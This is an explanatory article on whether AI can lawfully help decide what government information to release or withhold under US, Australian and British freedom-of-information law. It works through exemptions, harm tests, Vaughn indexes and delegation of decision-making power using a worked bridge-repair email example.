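# Using AI to decide what government information to release or withhold: can it satisfy administrative law?

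## How are information requests decided, and what could be automated?

Freedom of information (FOI) laws give people an enforceable right to official records, subject to exemptions. The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966, and Australia and the United Kingdom passed Acts of the same name in 1982 and 2000. Under the British Act, anyone who asks a public body for information has a right to be told in writing whether the body holds it and, if so, to receive it.

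An exemption is a legal ground on which an agency may withhold, or keep back, all or part of a record. The US Act has nine exemptions, which protect interests such as national security and personal privacy. British bodies may also refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer.

Administrative law governs decisions to withhold information because they are exercises of public power. It sets out how public bodies must make decisions, explain them and answer for them on review. Agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, and whether the resulting decisions can be lawful depends a good deal on which parts they use it for.

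### One request, from receipt to appeal

Suppose a resident asks a transport department for all its emails about the repair of a particular bridge. Staff log and acknowledge the request, and the time limit for responding begins to run. US agencies have 20 working days, according to *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026). They can take up to ten more in "unusual circumstances", and the count pauses while they wait for the requester to supply further information. British bodies also have 20 working days, with some extensions. If the request is too vague to act on, staff ask the requester to clarify it. This happened with 2,010 of the 20,592 requests that British central government received in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026).

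The officer then works out who would have written about the bridge and searches mailboxes and shared drives. Suppose this produces 900 emails. Many are duplicates or mention the bridge only in passing, so the officer sorts them for relevance and is left with 140. Outsiders can't easily detect a poor search, partly because agencies do not always keep evidence that a search was done well. IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test* described a May 2026 audit of three Australian agencies. For 79% of the requests the auditors examined, the agencies had not met their own requirements for showing that the search was reasonable, and for 30% there was no evident record of the decision. The manual process is therefore an inconsistent standard for judging a machine.

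Exemption review is the slow part. The officer reads the 140 emails line by line and finds an engineer's mobile number, a contractor's unit prices, a lawyer's opinion and an official's early view that the bridge should close. Each may fall under a different exemption, with its own legal test. A mobile number is easy to recognise, but the officer may need to know about events not described in the email to decide whether the official's view was still advice or had by then become the department's settled position.

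The officer then blacks out the exempt passages (redaction) and prepares the rest for release. The US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports 824,767 requests in the 2025 fiscal year on which agencies decided whether exemptions applied. Agencies released records in part in 74.8% of them, released records in full in 18.9%, and refused everything in 6.3%. A decision on a request therefore usually consists of smaller decisions about sentences, names and numbers. The two privacy exemptions made up 61% of all the exemptions that agencies cited, and the exemption for law enforcement techniques made up another 23%. In Britain, too, personal information is by far the most common ground for withholding information.

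Before releasing records, the department may consult others with a stake in them. The contractor may get a chance to object to the release of its prices, and another agency may want a say over emails its staff wrote. US agencies received 8,117 consultations from one another in fiscal year 2025. The department considers any objections but makes the final decision.

The department then tells the resident, in a decision letter, what it is releasing, what it is withholding and on what grounds, and how to challenge the decision. In the United States, the resident would normally start with an administrative appeal. CSOSA (2026), a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, defines this as a request for review "at a higher administrative level" of the same agency. After that, the resident can sue. In Scotland, the requester asks the public body to review its decision and can then appeal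 to an independent commissioner.

Outside reviewers work in two ways. In merits review, the reviewer decides the matter afresh, for example by asking whether the exemption covers the email about closing the bridge. US courts do this in FOIA cases and call it *de novo* review. In judicial review, a court asks only whether the agency decided lawfully, such as whether it applied the right legal test and followed a fair procedure. A court that finds a fault will usually send the decision back to the agency instead of substituting its own. This matters for machine-assisted decisions because a reviewer who decides afresh can correct a bad redaction without learning how it was made.

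Only 1% of Scottish requests reached the commissioner in 2025–26, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* (2026). The commissioner found wholly or partly for the requester in 77% of the 301 cases that ended in a formal decision. People appeal the refusals they think are wrong, so this figure is not the error rate for all refusals, but it suggests that a fair number of mistakes go unchallenged.

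### Three roles for a machine

Software can find records or passages for a person to judge one by one. It can also propose an answer, such as "withhold this sentence on privacy grounds", which a person approves or changes. Or it can decide alone, with its output taking effect without a person deciding the individual case. Only in this last case is the result an *automated decision*. A decision that a person makes on the basis of a machine's suggestion, ranking or draft is an *AI-assisted decision*.

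| Task | Finding | Proposing | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ranks the 900 emails by likely relevance; an officer reads them | Puts forward a set of 140 for an officer to confirm | Drops emails below a cut-off score, unread |
| Exemption review | Highlights names and phone numbers for an officer to consider | Marks redactions and cites an exemption for each | Redacts and releases the emails |
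| Letter drafting | Retrieves standard wording and earlier letters | Drafts the letter, with reasons, for signature | Sends the letter |

Most current uses of search software sit on the left of this scale. The College of Information (INFO)'s *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* points out that lawyers in large commercial cases already rely on "technology assisted review", a form of machine learning that searches and filters huge collections of documents. An officer decides whether to release the emails that a search tool returns, but when the tool ranks an email too low for anyone to open, that ranking in practice settles the outcome. The same is true of an exemption tool if staff read only the passages it flags.

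Exemption review can sit anywhere on the scale, and small design choices change its position. Software that highlights a phone number leaves the officer to decide whether to redact it, while software that blacks out the number in advance proposes a redaction that the officer must make an effort to remove. It matters little if a machine writes and sends an acknowledgement, but a letter that gives reasons for withholding is part of the decision itself.

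Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, similarly rates acknowledging requests, answering questions about progress, and sorting and de-duplicating documents as low risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026). AI does these tasks fairly well and errors do little damage, whereas he puts the decisions at the core of FOIA at the high-risk end. The US National Archives also wrote in a 2025 report, quoted in Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help 'fight AI with AI'* (2026), that AI may help with processing but is "not a substitute for a FOIA professional's judgment" on exemptions. Almost 20% of the agencies that answered the Archives' survey said they used AI or machine learning on requests.

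The more ambitious proposals would combine the tasks. Baron and Wilczek foresee "agentic" AI, software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal, running through a single FOIA workflow. Marshall can easily imagine a system that interprets the request, locates the records, redacts them and replies, but doubts that it is worth working towards.

### How a language model labels a passage

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. An agency can use one for *sensitivity classification*, the sorting of passages into exempt and not exempt, by giving it an instruction ("Does this passage identify a private individual? Answer EXEMPT or NOT EXEMPT") followed by the passage. The model calculates how likely each possible continuation is, and the software usually takes the most likely label as the answer. The instruction can also ask for an explanation,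 which the model generates in the same way, a piece at a time. The explanation can influence the label only if it comes first, because the model then predicts the label from text that includes the explanation. The model can draw only on its training and the text the agency gives it. If the email about closing the bridge does not show whether the department had already made its decision, the model cannot determine this unless someone supplies the file.

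Two measures describe how well the system works. *Recall* is the share of exempt passages that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged passages that are exempt. Suppose ten of the 100 passages in the bridge emails are exempt, and the system flags twelve passages, eight of them correctly. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%. If nobody checks, the department releases the two exempt passages that the system missed, perhaps including the engineer's phone number, and withholds four that the resident had a right to see.

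An agency can always raise recall by accepting lower precision. A system that flagged all 100 passages would have perfect recall and 10% precision, and would release nothing. Plain accuracy is a poor guide. The system in the example labels 94 of the 100 passages correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would label 90 correctly. In a test, "truly exempt" means exempt in the opinion of whoever prepared the answers, and experienced officers can disagree.

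### Why agencies want automation

The pressure is greatest in the United States. Federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, 14% more than the year before and 2.4 times the 713,168 received in 2015. They closed a record 1,635,055, but the backlog of requests past the legal deadline still rose by 27% to 339,671. Requests on the "simple" track took 49 days on average. Appeals within agencies rose by 59% to 32,059, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled.

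Meanwhile the workforce shrank from the equivalent of 5,628 full-time staff to 4,823, according to the Department of Justice, and the number of requests closed per full-time post rose from about 266 to about 339 in a year. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal FOIA ombudsman, notes that many experienced officers were among those who left. Michele Kimball, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* (2026), blames delays on shortages of both staff and technology, and asks Congress for money as well as better tools. The backlog is therefore not a purely technical problem, since some of it results from staffing decisions.

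Trends are more mixed in Australia and Britain. Australian agencies and ministers received a record 43,456 requests in 2024–25, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator. The OAIC later reported receiving 1,182 requests for extra time in the nine months to March 2026, up from 569 in the same months a year earlier. Requests to British government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545. Yet British central government as a whole answered 89% of requests on time in the first quarter of 2026, up from 76% a year before. Total requests fell by 10% in that quarter because of a drop at The National Archives, which has been taking in millions of military service records. Requests to other bodies rose overall.

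AI is also adding to the demand. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, estimates that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests that the US Department of Education received in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) relays that estimate and reports that SmartProcure and Pursuit, two companies that gather public records in bulk to sell as business leads, each send about 180,000 requests a year. Some states have responded with new limits. Indiana, for example, now lets agencies refuse requests that they suspect are data scraping.

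In Scotland, information requests rose by 13% to 111,241, and appeals to the commissioner rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year. The commissioner's office found that 34% of appeals in one three-month period were machine-generated. The commissioner, David Hamilton, says AI tools often suggest widening a request to cover things the person may not want to know. In *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), the UK Information Commissioner's Office describes requests that misquote the law and need clarification before anyone can start on them.

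It is less clear how much of the overall growth comes from AI. In *Asking for more* (2026), Martin Rosenbaum, a British journalist who specialises in FOI, says only that AI is "probably" one cause of the jump in requests to departments. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security, which holds immigration files, accounts for more than half of the year's increase. Cuillier's estimate is for a different department.

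Officials also have to read and redact records outside FOI law, such as when they declassify secret records or carry out a one-off disclosure law like the 1992 Act that opened US government files on the assassination of President Kennedy. Old records also pile up waiting for review. The US National Archives holds 634 million White House emails, and Baron and Wilczek report that less than 1% of them are open to the public, largely because archivists check them by hand for personal and other exempt information. Under the Archives' present policy, the emails from George W. Bush's presidency that contain personal information will not all be open until 2084.

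## What must a decision to withhold show?

To withhold a passage lawfully, a US agency must fit it under an exemption and foresee harm from its release. The agency must also release whatever it can separate from the exempt part, mark what it has removed, and be ready to prove all of this in court. Australian and British bodies have similar duties, but they often have to weigh the public interest where a US agency considers harm.

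### What the statutes require

The US Act, section 552 of title 5 of the federal code (govinfo, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*), lists nine exemptions in subsection (b). In 2016 Congress added the *foreseeable harm standard* in paragraph (a)(8). An agency may now withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees" that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if other law forbids disclosure. In *Jason Leopold v. DOJ* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the standard applies to every exemption except Exemption 3, which covers material that another statute protects.

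An agency that cannot release a whole record must consider releasing part of it and take reasonable steps to separate and release whatever is not exempt. Lawyers call this duty *segregability*. The agency must mark on the released copy how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible. It can omit these marks if they would harm the interest the exemption protects. It must also tell the requester its reasons, estimate how much it is withholding, and give the names and titles or positions of the people responsible for a refusal. The requirement to name those people bears on whether a computer can make the decision.

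If the requester sues, the court decides the matter afresh and "the burden is on the agency to sustain its action", so the requester does not have to prove that a blacked-out sentence is harmless. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2*, a chapter of its guide to the Act, calls these rules "atypical" in administrative law, where courts normally uphold a decision that substantial evidence supports.

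Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 has two kinds of exemption. Some, such as the one for legal professional privilege, apply outright. Others are conditional, including those for deliberative material, personal privacy and business information. Under section 11A, an agency must release a conditionally exempt document unless access at that time would, on balance, be contrary to the public interest. Section 11B lists factors that favour access, such as informing debate on a matter of public importance and promoting effective oversight of public spending. It also lists factors the agency must ignore, including embarrassment to the government, the author's seniority, and the chance that the applicant will misunderstand the document.

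Section 22 requires the agency to provide an edited copy, without the exempt or irrelevant material, where it is reasonably practicable to make one. Section 26 requires a statement of reasons that sets out the agency's findings on material questions of fact, the material it based them on and, for a conditionally exempt document, the public interest factors it took into account. If the applicant takes the case to the tribunal, section 61 puts the onus on the agency to justify its decision. An Australian applicant is therefore entitled to findings and evidence with the decision, while an American applicant often has to sue to get anything comparable.

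In the United Kingdom, section 2 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes some exemptions absolute and the rest qualified. A public body may rely on a qualified exemption only if the public interest in maintaining it outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so if the two are equal, it must release the information. Because the right of access is to information, not to whole documents, the body must release the parts of a document that are not exempt. Its refusal notice under section 17 must specify the exemption, explain why it applies if that is not apparent, and give reasons for the public interest decision. The notice can omit an explanation that would disclose exempt information.

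### The Vaughn index

The US burden of proof had little effect at first, because an agency could meet it by asserting that its records were exempt. *Robert G. Vaughn, Appellant, v. Bernard Rosen* (Judge Wilkey, 1973) concerned a law professor's request for the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused, claiming three exemptions. Its only evidence about the documents was an affidavit in which an official gave the opinion that they were exempt, without describing their contents. The trial judge accepted this.

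In Vaughn v. Rosen, the D.C. Circuit did not accept the agency's general description of the papers it had withheld, because Vaughn could not contest a description of papers he had never seen. A judge could read them in private, but with many hundreds of pages the judge would be doing the requester's work with nobody to argue the other side. Agencies also had good reason to claim that too much was exempt, because they lost little by doing so and left the courts to find the parts that should have been public.

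Wilkey announced that courts would no longer accept "conclusory and generalized allegations of exemptions". An agency would have to divide its documents into manageable parts, identify the parts it considered exempt, and link each one to a justification. He thought it "preposterous" to argue that all of the information was equally exempt on every ground the agency claimed.

Lawyers call the resulting list a *Vaughn index*. It has no fixed form, but a useful entry:

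- identifies the record by date, type, author and recipient
- says which part the agency has withheld, and describes it without giving away the secret
- names the exemption and explains why it applies
- explains what harm the agency foresees, unless a sworn declaration filed with the index does so
- confirms that the agency has released everything it could separate.

Courts have made agencies try again after they failed to show several of these things. The Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a collection of rulings, includes a 2012 case in which a judge could not tell whether the Federal Communications Commission had redacted whole documents or only portions. In September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a judge faulted the office that oversees US intelligence agencies for explanations that did not specify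 what material was on which page. The office had also given its justification in identical language each time it withheld classified material.

Agencies can take some shortcuts when justifying what they withhold. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes coded indexes, in which the agency explains why it withheld each category of material and then marks the category on each document. Courts also accept sample documents when many records raise the same issue. They do not expect a description so detailed that it reveals the withheld information, and may read the records privately instead.

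Agencies usually produce the index only after a requester has sued. The decision letter can be much shorter, although FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* notes that in 2022 the Attorney General directed agencies to address foreseeable harm in their final response letters.

### Advice given before a decision

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that would be privileged in litigation. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5*, agencies most often rely on three privileges: the deliberative process privilege, attorney-client privilege, and the work-product privilege for material lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. The exemption can also cover communications with outside consultants who in effect work as agency staff. In a 2001 case about Indian tribes that had written to the Interior Department, the Supreme Court held that it does not cover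 communications with outsiders seeking a government benefit at the expense of other applicants.

The *deliberative process privilege* protects opinions, recommendations and discussions that contribute to a government decision. It is meant to let officials give candid advice and to keep the public from mistaking a rejected argument for the agency's actual reasons. It applies only to documents that are both predecisional (written before the agency settled the matter) and deliberative (part of the discussion about what to do). It does not apply to records created at least 25 years before the request.

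Judge Millett (2021), in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, applied these tests to a varied set of records. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee to persuade a suspect to click on a link. It installed software that revealed the location of his computer, and he turned out to be a 15-year-old who had been sending bomb threats to his school. The public learned of the ruse in 2014, and news organisations asked for the FBI's records. The D.C. Circuit reached these conclusions:

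| Records | Privileged? | Foreseeable harm shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about the FBI director's draft letter to the *New York Times* | Yes | Yes |
| Emails about changing the rules for undercover work | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts of an Inspector General's report on the ruse | Yes | No |
| The FBI's factual corrections to that report | No | No |
| Draft slides explaining existing policy | No | No |

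The FBI could withhold only the two groups of emails. An agency must generally release factual material, even from a document full of advice, unless the facts would "inevitably reveal" the deliberations. The FBI could not withhold the corrections because officials had entered them on a form with blanks for the location of an error, the fact in question and the proposed change, which left no apparent room for opinion. The slides were drafts, but they described an existing policy, so their draft status did not justify withholding them.

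The emails about the director's letter were harder to judge. The letter defended an existing policy, which would normally mean the FBI had already made its decision. Millett still found the emails predecisional because Congress and the press were pressing the FBI to change the policy, and its survival was in doubt. The evidence for this included senators' letters and a newspaper editorial, so someone who read only the emails might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

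An agency claiming the deliberative process privilege must also correctly identify the decision the document relates to. The Justice Department failed to do this when it tried to withhold a memorandum to Attorney General William Barr about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The D.C. Circuit (2022) explained that the department's submissions gave no indication that the memorandum related to Barr's decision about making a public statement, so the department had not justified the privilege.

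### Showing harm

The draft Inspector General's report is the most instructive record in the FBI case because the government chose the right exemption and still lost. The FBI's main declaration covered the harm from releasing all its deliberative records in two "umbrella paragraphs", and the Justice Department's declaration on the draft report was no more specific. Both predicted, in effect, that officials would discuss matters less openly if their preliminary views might become public, which could be said of any advice. Millett noted that the same FBI official had used very similar wording in a 2008 case, eight years before Congress added the harm standard.

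The court required "a focused and concrete demonstration" of why disclosing this type of material, in this context, would impede the agency's deliberations. The agency must show that disclosure "would" impede them, not merely that it "could". It can group similar records together, but must show the harm separately for each group. Fear of embarrassment is not enough. By contrast, in an earlier case that the government won, the State Department had redacted parts of two records totalling four pages and supplied several pages explaining their role and the damage that release would cause.

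The government tried again to withhold the same drafts of the report under the same exemption, but with fuller declarations. In them, it explained that releasing drafts would make later reviews less accurate and cause confusion about the Inspector General's final view. This time the trial judge accepted the declarations, according to the Department of Justice's *Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022).

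A court can accept a weak declaration when the harm is obvious from the circumstances. The Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025) summarises a D.C. Circuit ruling on records about the choice of a chief judge for the US military commissions. The court thought the government's statements had "the flavor of the boilerplate", but accepted them because the harm from exposing frank discussion of the candidates was "manifest". It also confirmed that Exemption 5 does not involve weighing the public interest, even if the requester alleges misconduct. An Australian or British official would have to weigh that interest before withholding comparable advice.

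The government lost on segregability, however. Its staff had gone through the documents line by line and released the non-exempt parts, but had not considered whether they could release any *exempt* parts without harm. US officials therefore have to consider whether releasing a passage would cause harm, even when they have correctly classified it as exempt.

The Department of Justice's *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025) concerns emails at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The judge upheld the withholdings that the agency's index linked to a proposed climate rule, but not those in three entries about "various rulemakings". Without knowing which rules the staff were discussing, she could not tell whether the emails came before a decision or whether releasing them would do harm. She also suspected that the agency could have released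 mentions of upcoming meetings.

In *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (August 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to rule on redactions under Exemptions 4, 5 and 6, which cover business information, internal advice and personal privacy. The agency had offered no evidence of harm. The judge gave it another chance to supply that evidence and did not order the redacted material released.

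Eight days later, a different judge in the same court ruled for the government in a case brought by National Public Radio. Law.co lists the opinion under a garbled name, *National Public Radio, Inc. v. National Public Radio, Inc* (2026). The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, had sent the White House budget office a three-page report on cutting its operations. The agency released the half describing steps already taken, such as placing 994 of its 1,147 federal employees on leave, and withheld most of the half containing proposals.

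The agency's declaration, much like the FBI's, predicted that release would "chill" frank dialogue. But it also identified the proposals, explained the budget office's role in reviewing them, and said that some "could be publicly unpopular". The judge, who had read the full report, found this specific enough. The point about unpopularity is in tension with the rule against relying on embarrassment. This ruling and *Rudometkin* suggest that courts apply the harm standard somewhat flexibly, particularly when a judge can see that a record is sensitive without much help from the agency.

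### One email, sentence by sentence

Suppose the transport department with the 140 bridge emails is a US federal agency. One of them, dated 4 March, is from a bridge engineer to the head of roads:

1. "The February inspection found cracks in two of the twelve bearings."
2. "I recommend closing the bridge to lorries until we replace them."
3. "I'm off tomorrow, so ring me at home on 555 0142."
4. "Harlow Steel has quoted $48,200 a bearing."
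5. "Our lawyer thinks a haulage firm would probably win if it sued us over a closure."

| Sentence | Likely label | Further finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fact | Not exempt | Release would not reveal the advice | Mostly the email itself |
| 2. Recommendation | Exemption 5, deliberative process | The decision was still open, and release would harm later deliberations | The decision file; an official who knows how the department decides on closures |
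| 3. Phone number | Exemption 6, privacy | Release would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy and cause harm | The staff directory; the engineer |
| 4. Price | Exemption 4, business information | The supplier keeps the price confidential, and release would cause harm | The supplier; the tender terms; published contracts |
| 5. Legal advice | Exemption 5, attorney-client privilege | The advice was confidential and remained so, and release would cause harm | The lawyer; a list of who received the advice |

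The department should release the first sentence. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) reports a recent ruling on records of a child abuse and neglect investigation. The Air Force properly withheld advice, but wrongly redacted passages that only recounted events and directives from superiors to subordinates. If the second sentence had been written by the head of roads to the engineer and said "close the bridge to lorries", it would probably be an instruction to carry out a decision, and the privilege would be much harder to claim.

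The second sentence is plainly a recommendation, but the department still has to show when the head of roads made the decision. It must also check whether it later adopted the email as its official reasoning, which would end the protection. Following the engineer's advice would not alone count as adoption. In the National Public Radio case, the judge required concrete evidence that the decision-maker had relied on the document's analysis and incorporated it into the final decision.

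A poor index entry for this sentence would read: "Email about bridge. Exemption 5. Release would chill frank discussion." A better one might read: "Email of 4 March from bridge engineer to head of roads. Second sentence withheld under Exemption 5, as a recommendation on traffic restrictions made 16 days before the head of roads decided on them. Engineers propose restrictions before tests are complete. If rejected proposals became public, engineers would wait for the results, and unsafe bridges would stay open longer." The date of the decision and the information about how engineers behave are not in the email, so someone has to find them out, and the prediction about the effects of release has to be true.

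The home phone number is the easiest of the five to justify withholding. A short explanation of the harm would probably be enough, although *Freedom Watch* shows that an agency cannot omit the explanation. The answer would change if the number were also the department's emergency line and appeared on a sign at the bridge.

The test for withholding the price changed in 2019, when the Supreme Court replaced the lower courts' test for confidential business information, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Freedom Watch*. Agencies had often needed to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. They now ask mainly whether the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private, and perhaps also whether the government gave an assurance of privacy. Reviewers or software relying on older decisions could apply the wrong test. Even if the price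 meets this test, the foreseeable harm standard still applies. The supplier's name may be releasable even if the price is not, in which case the department should black out only the price.

The fifth sentence reports a lawyer's opinion, so the department must show that the lawyer gave it in confidence and that nobody has since shared it outside the department. If the lawyer prepared the advice because of a likely lawsuit, the work-product privilege may apply too. In Law.co's *Sharpe v. Department of the Navy* (2026), a Navy lawyer had written a draft memo about access to investigative reports, and the requester argued that no litigation was expected at the time. As evidence that it was, the judge pointed to a law firm's complaint, dated four days before the lawyer sent the memo for review, which warned that refusing the records would be "arbitrary, capricious, and an abuse of discretion".

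*Sharpe* also set a lower standard for showing harm from releasing lawyers' work product, on the ground that the harm is more self-evident and agencies have less scope to overuse the privilege. Agencies must still show harm separately from the exemption. According to the Department of Justice's *Reporters Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. U.S. Customs & Border Protect* (2021), the same judge had held in an earlier case about legal advice and other internal records that "agencies must make two showings", one on the exemption and one on harm.

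In Australia and Britain, the second sentence would require a public interest decision. The official would weigh the public's interest in the safety of the bridge against the value of protecting candid advice. An Australian official could not consider the embarrassment of having left the bridge open. Legal professional privilege is an outright exemption in Australia, but it is qualified in Britain, so a British public body would also have to weigh the public interest when deciding whether to withhold the legal advice.

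### Facts outside the email

A reader can tell from the email alone that it contains a phone number, a price, a factual statement, a recommendation and a reference to a lawyer, and software could plausibly do the same. But the wording of a document can mislead. In *Sharpe*, a banner marking each page as attorney work product helped support the Navy's claim, while the word "draft" did not help justify withholding the FBI's slides.

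Other tests depend on context. One is **whether a decision was still pending**, as the emails about the FBI director's letter showed. A signed order or the minutes of a meeting may show whether the department had decided, or only the head of roads may remember.

**What is already public** can matter just as much. If the department has published the inspection report, it has little reason to withhold the same findings elsewhere. If it has published the engineer's recommendation, it would struggle to explain what further harm releasing the email could do. In the National Public Radio case, the broadcaster argued that the agency had adopted the secret proposals, citing an official's testimony in a different lawsuit and a notice to Congress. The judge had to compare both with the report before rejecting the argument.

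Judging **what harm would follow** from release means predicting how people will behave. Courts often take account of an agency's judgment on this, particularly in national security cases, but someone has to make that judgment. That person needs to know what the record was for, who relied on it and what those people would do differently if it became public.

**A third party's views** may not be recorded anywhere until the agency asks for them. Harlow Steel might object strongly to releasing its quote, or it might have put the same price on its website. In 2026 former President Joe Biden tried to prevent the Justice Department from releasing recordings and transcripts of his conversations with his ghostwriter, Mark Zwonitzer. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the department had obtained the recordings under an agreement limiting their use to a special counsel's investigation. One judge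 on that court would have blocked their release during the appeal. The Department of Justice's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026) describes how the department negotiated redactions with Biden's lawyers before making its final decision. A system given only the transcripts might have no information about the agreement or the negotiations.

Finally, the department has to consider **what people could piece together from other releases**. Suppose that last month it published the total cost of the new bearings, $578,400. The first sentence of the email says that there are twelve, so anyone could work out that each cost $48,200, and blacking out the price would not conceal it. If the total is not yet public, the department has to consider whether releasing it later would expose the price. An officer who judges each sentence separately could easily miss this. In some national security cases, even the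 dates and lengths of records may be revealing. The Department of Justice's guide cites a 2020 ruling in which a court accepted this about classified CIA records.

Software could obtain some of this context if the department connected it to decision files, published contracts and earlier releases. It could then find the date of the closure order, or find that the price was already public. It could not find an objection that Harlow Steel had not yet made, or an official's assessment of harm that nobody had written down. The amount of outside information needed is probably small for many of the privacy redactions that make up most of the US workload, and much larger for the deliberative process privilege, even when the recommendation is only one sentence long.

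## Can a computer lawfully make the decision?

Freedom of information laws assign judgments about harm and the public interest to particular people or bodies. As a general rule of administrative law, whoever receives a statutory power must exercise it personally or through someone the law allows to act for them, because the legislature chose that person or body and the public needs to know whom to hold to account. An official therefore cannot hand a decision to a contractor merely because the contractor would make it well.

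Software fits neither role easily, because nobody can appoint a program to a public office or discipline it for wrongly refusing a request. An agency that wants a program to decide alone must therefore argue either that an official made the decision and used the program only as a tool, or that a statute allows the program's output to count as an official's decision.

Agencies have much less legal difficulty with programs that only assist officials. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, notes that a department needs no legislation to automate general administrative tasks such as allocating its correspondence. The Australian government takes the same view of programs that make calculations or recommend an outcome to an official, but this does not settle how much the official must then do.

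### Who holds the power to refuse

Section 23 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act allows the responsible minister or the head of the agency to decide a request. Other officers may decide under arrangements that the minister or agency head has approved. The section does not mention computer programs, and "officer" is hard to read as including them. Under section 26, the notice of a refusal must give the name and designation of the person who made the decision.

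In the US, section 552(a)(6)(C) requires agencies to name the people responsible for a refusal, and this can have consequences for them. If a court orders an agency to release records, awards the requester legal costs and finds signs of arbitrary conduct, the Special Counsel, who investigates misconduct by federal employees, must consider whether to seek discipline against the person mainly responsible.

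An agency could formally meet the Act's duty to name the person "responsible" for a refusal by naming its chief FOIA officer in every letter its software sent. The Act does not specify how much that person must have done, so the duty does not ban automation outright. It does suggest that Congress expected a human to be responsible for each refusal. US courts generally let officials delegate their powers to subordinates, but in a 2004 telecommunications case the D.C. Circuit held that delegating them to outsiders requires clear permission from Congress. A program that an agency runs itself fits neither category, but one that a contractor supplies and controls looks more like an outsider.

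British law seems more flexible at first. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 places most duties on the public authority as a body and lets it decide which staff will act. Ministers' powers follow the *Carltona* principle, named after a food manufacturer whose factory the government requisitioned in wartime. The company objected that an official, not the minister, had made the decision. In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, and that a responsible official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister answers for it to Parliament.

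This reasoning could extend to software, since a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for an official. But the court assumed that a responsible person would consider the matter. Parliament also passed a specific provision, in the Social Security Act 1998, to let a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. That would have been unnecessary if *Carltona* clearly covered computers, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

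Section 36 of the British FOI Act is clearer on this question. It covers information whose release would be likely to inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. For almost all such information, the exemption applies only if a "qualified person" reasonably concludes that release would cause this harm or be likely to. In a government department, that person is a minister. Officials can prepare the case and, once the minister has formed an opinion, weigh the public interest. They cannot form the opinion for the minister, so their software presumably cannot either.

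### The tax letter that nobody read

The best-known Australian case on this problem, the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), concerned a form letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, wanted Pintarich to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest, according to Celantano's notes.

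Celantano then entered some information into a "template bulk issue letter". The system generated a letter and sent it without him reading it. The letter offered to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed money because of this offer and paid by the deadline. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed the interest. By May 2015 it was demanding $344,604.90.

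Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled most of the interest and could not decide the matter again. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed that the letter, read naturally, cancelled most of the interest, but they ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel the interest required "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

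Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. An agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer was thinking, particularly when a bank may have lent money because of it.

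The majority took its test from a case about when an immigration tribunal's decision became final, in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion. Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that the test might not suit every issue, and thought that a mix-up like Celantano's was unlikely to happen often. They were not considering a system designed to make decisions by itself. Their ruling therefore does not make every automated decision void, but an agency without a statute authorising such decisions would struggle to show that an official had made a decision if no official had considered the matter.

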